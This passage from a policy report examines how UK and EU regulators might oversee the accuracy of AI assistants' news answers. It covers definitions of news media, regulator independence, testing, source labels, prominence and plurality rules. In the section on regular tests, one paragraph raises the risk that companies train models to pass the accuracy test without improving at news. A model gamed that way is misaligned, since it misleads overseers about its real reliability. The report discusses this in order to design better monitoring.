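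### Who counts as news media

Any rule that protects journalism from AI companies, or exempts journalism from a duty on them, needs a definition of journalism. Europe's newest definition is in Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act, which has applied since August 2025. A media organisation can declare to a very large platform that it is editorially independent of governments and parties, that it answers to a regulator or a recognised self-regulatory body, and that it doesn't publish AI-generated content without human review. A platform that accepts the declaration must normally give the organisation its reasons and 24 hours to reply before removing or restricting the organisation's content for breaking the platform's terms.

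An assistant couldn't truthfully make that declaration, because nobody reviews its answers. This is a sensible way to separate assistants from the press without judging whether anything they say is true. But Article 18 protects journalism only on platforms. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, so Article 18 gives a broadcaster no right to a hearing before ChatGPT stops using its reports.

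The UK's Online Safety Act defines a category of "recognised news publisher". The BBC and other licensed broadcasters qualify automatically. Any other publisher must, among other conditions, have publishing news as a principal purpose, work under editorial control, follow a standards code (which it may write itself), handle complaints and have a UK address. Recognised news publishers can't commit the false communications offence, and the largest platforms will have to notify them before taking down their journalism.

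Both definitions, like ACMA's test, are based on an organisation's procedures, so a propaganda site can qualify by writing a code and appointing an editor. A stricter test would exclude more such publishers but give whoever applies it more power over the press. The European version already carries some of that risk. If a platform reasonably doubts that an outlet answers to a proper regulator or press body, it must ask that body, and in a country where the government controls the regulator, the reply may depend on how the outlet covers the government.

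Leaving an outlet off a list would do more harm if assistants had to favour listed outlets. A newspaper left off today still has its readers, but if most people got their news through assistants that favoured listed outlets, a new local site or an exiled newspaper could become very hard to find. It would be safer to use such lists to decide who can complain about misattribution, and to let assistants draw on any source.

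### How independent the regulators are

Critics of state judgments about news would worry less about a regulator that ministers can't influence, but ministers have at least some influence over all the main candidates.

| Regulator | Who chooses its leaders | Formal influence of governments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ofcom | Ministers appoint the chair | Ministers set priorities and can order changes to online safety codes for exceptional reasons |
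| CMA | Ministers appoint the chair | Ministers issue a "strategic steer" |
| European Commission | National governments propose commissioners and the European Parliament approves them | Commissioners may not take instructions from governments |
| German state media authorities | Varies by state; councils include many social groups | State governments can generally check only whether they follow the law |

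Ofcom has a good record of ruling against powerful broadcasters, and ministers have no say in its decisions on particular programmes. Ministers have more influence over its online work, because they can order changes to a code for exceptional reasons, including public safety and relations with foreign governments. If Parliament put an accuracy duty into the Online Safety Act, it would need to exclude that duty from this power.

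The CMA is the clearest warning that ministers can replace a regulator's leadership over a difference in policy. In January 2025 they removed its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, and appointed Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, as interim chair. The CMA still imposed its requirements on Google the following year.

The Digital Services Act requires the national regulators that work with the Commission to be completely independent, but the Commission enforces the Act while also serving as the EU's executive. It also faces pressure from Washington. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and export controls against countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. In December the US government barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most closely associated with the Act, from entering the country, together with four people from European groups that campaign against disinformation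 and online hate. Such measures could influence a commissioner deciding whether ChatGPT had misled voters, as well as the researchers who supplied the evidence.

The German authorities are the best protected. Germany's constitutional court requires broadcasting supervision to keep its distance from the state, a rule that stems from the Nazis' control of radio. The authorities get most of their money from a fixed share of the household broadcasting fee, which a government can't easily cut to punish a decision. Their independence has limits, since state parliaments elect some of the directors and parties care who gets the posts. Independence also doesn't make their judgments right. They can already decide whether some online outlets have checked their facts properly, and an outlet that disagrees has to go to court.

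## Proposals for dividing the work between regulators

No existing regulator covers the whole problem, and several organisations have proposed ways to fill the gaps, usually based on what they know best. Broadcasters want regular tests and better visibility for public broadcasting, a think tank wants labels, and fact-checkers want someone to coordinate the response when false information spreads.

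### Regular independent tests

The EBU wants regular independent monitoring of AI assistants to follow its 2025 study. The EBU and the BBC also want AI companies to publish their own results by language and market. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that at a UN event in Geneva in July, the EBU called for enforceable accountability on accuracy.

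The EBU study is the obvious model for a permanent test, but broadcasters could no longer mark answers about their own journalism. In the study, Deutsche Welle's journalists found significant issues in 53% of answers, while the BBC's found them in 37%. The assistants may have handled Deutsche Welle's reporting worse, or its journalists may have marked more strictly. To find out which, a monitor could have each answer marked by two people who don't work for the broadcaster it cites and don't know which assistant wrote it.

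Election officials could write the questions about voting. For other news, editors from different kinds of outlet could suggest questions, and a university could draw the final list at random.

*Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got facts right but failed on context and judgement in ways that can subtly make conspiracy theories look legitimate. A monitor that relied only on automated fact-checking would miss these failures, so people would have to mark the answers. The EBU and BBC toolkit could serve as a marking scheme, since it also covers overconfident answers and answers that change to please the user.

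Marking would be the main cost. At 20 minutes per answer, marking as many answers as the EBU study did would take about 900 hours. A monthly test of that size would need about six full-time markers, or twelve if two people marked each answer. Large AI companies could pay for this through a compulsory fee, much as large online services already pay towards their supervision by Ofcom and the European Commission. A fee is safer than a grant because a company could withdraw a grant after a bad result.

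The test would also need many more than 30 questions to measure rare errors. If an assistant gets 3% of voting questions wrong, a 30-question test will probably reveal one mistake or none. With 500 questions, the measured error rate would usually be within about 1.5 percentage points of the true rate.

The main risk is that companies would train their models to pass the test without making them better at news in general. Writing new questions for each round, as the Stanford researchers did, makes this harder. The monitor could also keep its questions secret until the round ends, then publish them with all the answers so that anyone could check for political bias.

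### Labels that show an answer's sources

IPPR proposes standard "nutrition labels" that show where an AI answer about news comes from and what shaped it. Tobitt (2026) adds in *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* that the labels would show how a tool selects sources and give users more choice over those sources. In IPPR's test, 40% of the sources were news outlets and 23% were government websites. IPPR warns that the sources an AI tool cites "can change overnight", so each answer would need its own label.

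For the false answer about photo identification in the test case, a label might look like this:

| Line on the label | What the voter would see |
| --- | --- |
| Web search | Yes, today |
| Sources | One public broadcaster |
| Date of newest source | This week |
| Payment | The AI company pays this broadcaster |
| How the source was chosen | Relevance and date |

An answer could still be wrong even if everything on its label were true. The label would list the pages the search found, but it would not show whether the answer agreed with them or what the model had added from its training. IPPR had a similar difficulty when it counted sources, and it left out links at the bottom of answers because the tools might not have used them.

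The label could include a warning when a sentence doesn't match its source. Another AI model would have to check this for millions of answers, and it would sometimes be wrong too.

There is little direct evidence on whether source labels on AI answers change what readers believe. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports a survey suggesting that people trust AI answers only as much as the news brands cited in them. If so, the label above might make the voter more confident in the false answer. Few users would check the source themselves, since only one in four ChatGPT users in another survey said they clicked through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*).

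*News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality and fail to reduce misperceptions* (Kevin Aslett and colleagues, 2022) describes the best related experiment, which is about search results and social media. The researchers asked randomly chosen Americans to install a browser extension that showed NewsGuard's ratings of news sites. After three weeks, they found no average change in how much low-quality news people read and no reduction in belief in common false claims. The people who had read the most misinformation may have moved to somewhat better sources. NewsGuard's labels rated whole websites, whereas IPPR's would describe single answers, but the result is a reason to test a label before making it compulsory.

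Interface, which also supports labels, goes too far when it argues that including and labelling public service media "guarantees" trustworthy results. In the EBU study, a Radio France journalist asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and Gemini presented jokes from a satirical Radio France programme as fact. A label naming a public broadcaster as the source would have been correct but would not have made the answer trustworthy.

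The line about payment seems the most useful, because readers usually have no other way to learn that an AI company has a deal with an outlet it cites. It would take little work to add, and a regulator could easily check it against the company's contracts.

### Giving trusted news a better position

Public service broadcasters' channels already appear near the top of British television programme guides, and the Media Act 2024 gives their apps similar prominence on connected televisions. Ofcom recommended extending this prominence to YouTube in *Transmission Critical* (2025), its review of public service media, and asked the government to consider whether this needed legislation. It was more cautious about news on social media and other platforms, saying that the government might explore prominence there but that it would be complex because platforms promote content in different ways.

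In June 2026 the government published a Green Paper called *Watch this Space*. It consults on making social media and video-sharing platforms give prominence to news from public service media and "other trustworthy providers", which could include national and local newspapers (Mann, 2026, *UK plans trusted news source prominence*). Ministers are also considering special rules for times of unrest or crisis (Savage, 2026, *UK plans to give established media more visibility on YouTube and TikTok*). The media minister, Ian Murray, hoped the companies would cooperate but said legislation was possible.

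The German proposals cover more kinds of service. In *Handlungsempfehlungen zum Gutachten „Verantwortung digitaler Intermediäre für Inhalte und Medienvielfalt“*, Busch and Oster (2026) advise the states to make some large intermediaries favour especially trustworthy sources, such as public broadcasters and other quality journalism. They also want trustworthy providers, including public authorities and recognised research institutions, to be made more visible under the EU's Digital Services Act. To protect the range of opinion, they suggest a duty to show users minority and opposing views.

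Critics say such rules let the state pick its favourite outlets. In *Labour Party Plans to Pressure Facebook, YouTube to Promote BBC*, a post on the conservative American site NewsBusters, Graham (2026) accuses the left of insisting that its own media establishment is "trusted news". The language is partisan, but the objection is partly right, because somebody has to decide which outlets to list. Savage expects outlets, broadcasters and content creators to fight fiercely over who counts as trustworthy.

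Prominence rules are harder to defend for AI assistants than for television. Supporters can reply that such rules don't remove any outlet, and that British television has had similar ones for years without the BBC's rivals disappearing. But a television viewer can scroll past the BBC and see the other channels, while an assistant combines its sources into one answer, so its user may never learn which outlets a rule pushed out. The Public Interest News Foundation's *Could AI be a ‘force for good’ in local news?* warns that local publishers could become nearly invisible if AI tools leave them out.

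Prominence rules may not improve accuracy much, either. In the EBU study, AI assistants were instructed to use broadcasters' own reports, which is roughly what a prominence rule would require. They still made frequent errors, though they might have made even more without the instruction.

Full Fact proposes a narrower duty, under which large services would make high-quality information more visible only during defined high-risk periods, using published criteria and thresholds. Before an election, this could require assistants to show a fixed link to the electoral authority beside every answer about how to vote. The government would not have to decide which newspapers deserve trust. In the test case, the voter would see a link to the official page on identification next to the false answer, and some voters would click on it.

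### Counting AI summaries in plurality rules

Media plurality rules are meant to stop a few owners from controlling most of the news. In the UK they apply mainly when one company buys another. A minister can ask the CMA and Ofcom to examine a media merger, then block it or attach conditions. For newspapers, one of the permitted reasons for intervening is "the need for accurate presentation of news".

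*The future of news*, a 2024 report by a UK House of Lords committee, argued that Ofcom's framework for plurality was becoming outdated. The committee wanted the media ownership rules to cover online news intermediaries, and called their exclusion short-sighted because technology companies were getting much better at summarising news. The government worried that this would burden a very large number of companies, but the committee replied that the rules could apply to only the largest.

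The UK government updated the merger rules, but only for online newspapers and news magazines. Its *Consultation on updating the media mergers regime* explains that social networks and aggregators such as Google News fall outside the new definition because they lack "editorial control". They neither commission the news they carry nor decide to publish it first. That reasoning suits a list of other publishers' headlines better than it suits AI Overviews, because Google's software writes the text of the overviews.

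Ministers told the UK Parliament in May 2025 that they would keep the definitions they had first proposed, and CMS's *Government confirms reform to media ownership and merger control rules* says the change is now law. The government's wider reply to the Lords committee mostly pointed to work already under way at Ofcom and the CMA. Wiggin's *Future of News*, a law firm's summary, calls the reply "rather thin" on further steps.

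Removing the editorial control test would not bring Google's AI summaries under the rules. Most of a publication's readers, most of its editorial decisions, or its publisher's main or registered office must also be in the UK, and AI Overviews probably meet none of these conditions. More importantly, Google didn't need to buy a newspaper to become a large source of news. If it tried to buy one, Ofcom thinks the existing rules would probably apply, because they would cover the newspaper.

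The more useful reform is to review the whole news market regularly, whether or not anyone proposes a merger. The Media Reform Coalition's *MRC submission to DCMS consultation on media mergers legislation* (2025) calls for such reviews, with ownership caps that trigger action and remedies ranging from public interest obligations to breaking up a company. It says that changing the merger rules without dealing with online platforms "misses the wood for the trees".

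A review would first have to decide how to count an AI answer. If Google summarises a BBC report, the BBC supplies the facts and Google chooses the words and emphasis. Ofcom could publish two counts, one that attributes the answer to the BBC and one that attributes it to Google. The first count alone would hide Google's influence, and the second alone would hide how much AI answers depend on a few outlets. In IPPR's test, a single news brand received, on average, 34% of a tool's links to journalism.

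Plurality reform would do little for accuracy, however, because ten equally popular assistants could all give voters wrong answers. Reform would also be slow, since Parliament took until 2025 to act on Ofcom's 2021 recommendation to widen the merger rules.

### A lead regulator, a forum or an industry code

Full Fact says responsibility for elections, online safety and crisis communication in Britain is fragmented, with no single institution in charge overall. It proposes a statutory Information Resilience Unit to prepare for and coordinate responses to serious problems with public information. The unit would run drills, maintain an incident plan with agreed thresholds for action, and review what went wrong afterwards. Full Fact also wants providers of large platforms, search engines and AI systems to assess and reduce systemic risks, as the EU requires for the largest platforms and search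 engines.

The unit could do more for the voter in the test case than most of the regulators, because it could act within the week. An election official who heard about the false answer could report it to the unit, which could contact someone it already knew at the AI company. This would work only if the official heard about it in time, so the unit would also need to run its own tests.

A body close to the government's crisis response teams might also start treating embarrassing news as an incident. Parliament could reduce that risk by allowing the unit to make requests to AI companies only about errors on voting procedures and other settled facts, and by requiring it to publish every request. Full Fact can cite its YouGov poll as evidence of public concern, since 66% of respondents thought the government was doing too little about AI-generated misinformation. But that question wasn't about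 accidental mistakes by AI assistants, and it didn't ask whether people wanted a new public body.

A cheaper option is to make the existing regulators work together. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum brings together Ofcom, the CMA, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Financial Conduct Authority. The Lords committee found in 2024 that the forum had no project on how regulation affects news, and recommended creating one to cover privacy, advertising and competition. Publishers had complained, for example, that data protection proposals on cookies would cut their advertising income, a problem a privacy regulator working alone might overlook.

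The forum could do similar work on AI answers. If an AI Overview falsely describes a candidate as a fraudster and cites a broadcaster as the source, the Information Commissioner's Office has an interest in the personal data and the CMA has an interest in the attribution. The forum could agree on one place to send the evidence and on which regulator replies. But none of the four can order an AI company to reduce its errors about voting rules, and cooperation wouldn't give them that power.

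Parliament could instead name a lead regulator and give it that power. In the UK this would most likely be Ofcom, which is already preparing for more AI responsibilities, according to its AI plan. Companies and voters would then know whom to contact. But one body would have a great deal of influence over both broadcast news and AI answers, so political pressure on it would matter more. It would still need the CMA for Google's ranking and the Information Commissioner's Office for personal data.

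The EBU and BBC prefer industry-led solutions but also want regulators to consider acting urgently. They have invited technology companies to work with news organisations to develop standards for accuracy and transparency. British advertising offers a model for enforcing such standards. The industry-funded Advertising Standards Authority handles complaints about television and radio advertisements under an arrangement with Ofcom, and can refer a broadcaster that defies it to Ofcom for a penalty.

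An AI code could work in the same way. Companies and news organisations would write the standard, an independent body would test against it, and a regulator would step in when a company ignored the results. Without the regulator, a company could leave the code, as Twitter left the EU's disinformation code in 2023. Companies would still have a strong influence on the standard and a strong incentive to set it low, so the regulator should have to approve the code and be able to write its own if the companies' version is too weak.

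### Cost, speed and who could block each proposal

These are rough estimates for the UK, and they assume that Parliament has no other reason to reopen the relevant laws.

| Proposal | Cost | Time needed | Who could block it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent tests | Low | Months | AI companies, by restricting access |
| Source labels | Low to moderate | One to two years | AI companies, unless the law requires labels |
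| Preferred display of trusted news | Moderate | Two years or more | Platforms, Parliament, outlets left off the list |
| Plurality reviews | Moderate | Several years | Ministers |
| Cooperation Forum project | Very low | Months | The member regulators |
| Lead regulator with new powers | High | Several years | Parliament, or AI companies through the courts |
| Industry code with a regulator behind it | Moderate | One to two years | AI companies, until Parliament adds the legal power |

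Preferred display would probably face the most opposition and improve accuracy the least. *'Platforms Will Push Back'* (Taylor, 2026) examines whether forcing platforms to carry public service media is workable, and as its title suggests, resistance from platforms is one reason for doubt. American technology companies could also ask their government to treat the rule as a trade barrier, as they have done with Australia's law on paying for news.

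Independent tests are the easiest to start, because they don't need a new law. Abu-Fadel reports that NPR and NewsGuard ran theirs without any legal powers. But an AI company could make regular testing difficult by blocking automated questions or closing the testers' accounts. If Parliament wanted the tests to continue after a company received a bad score, it would need to give the testers a legal right of access.
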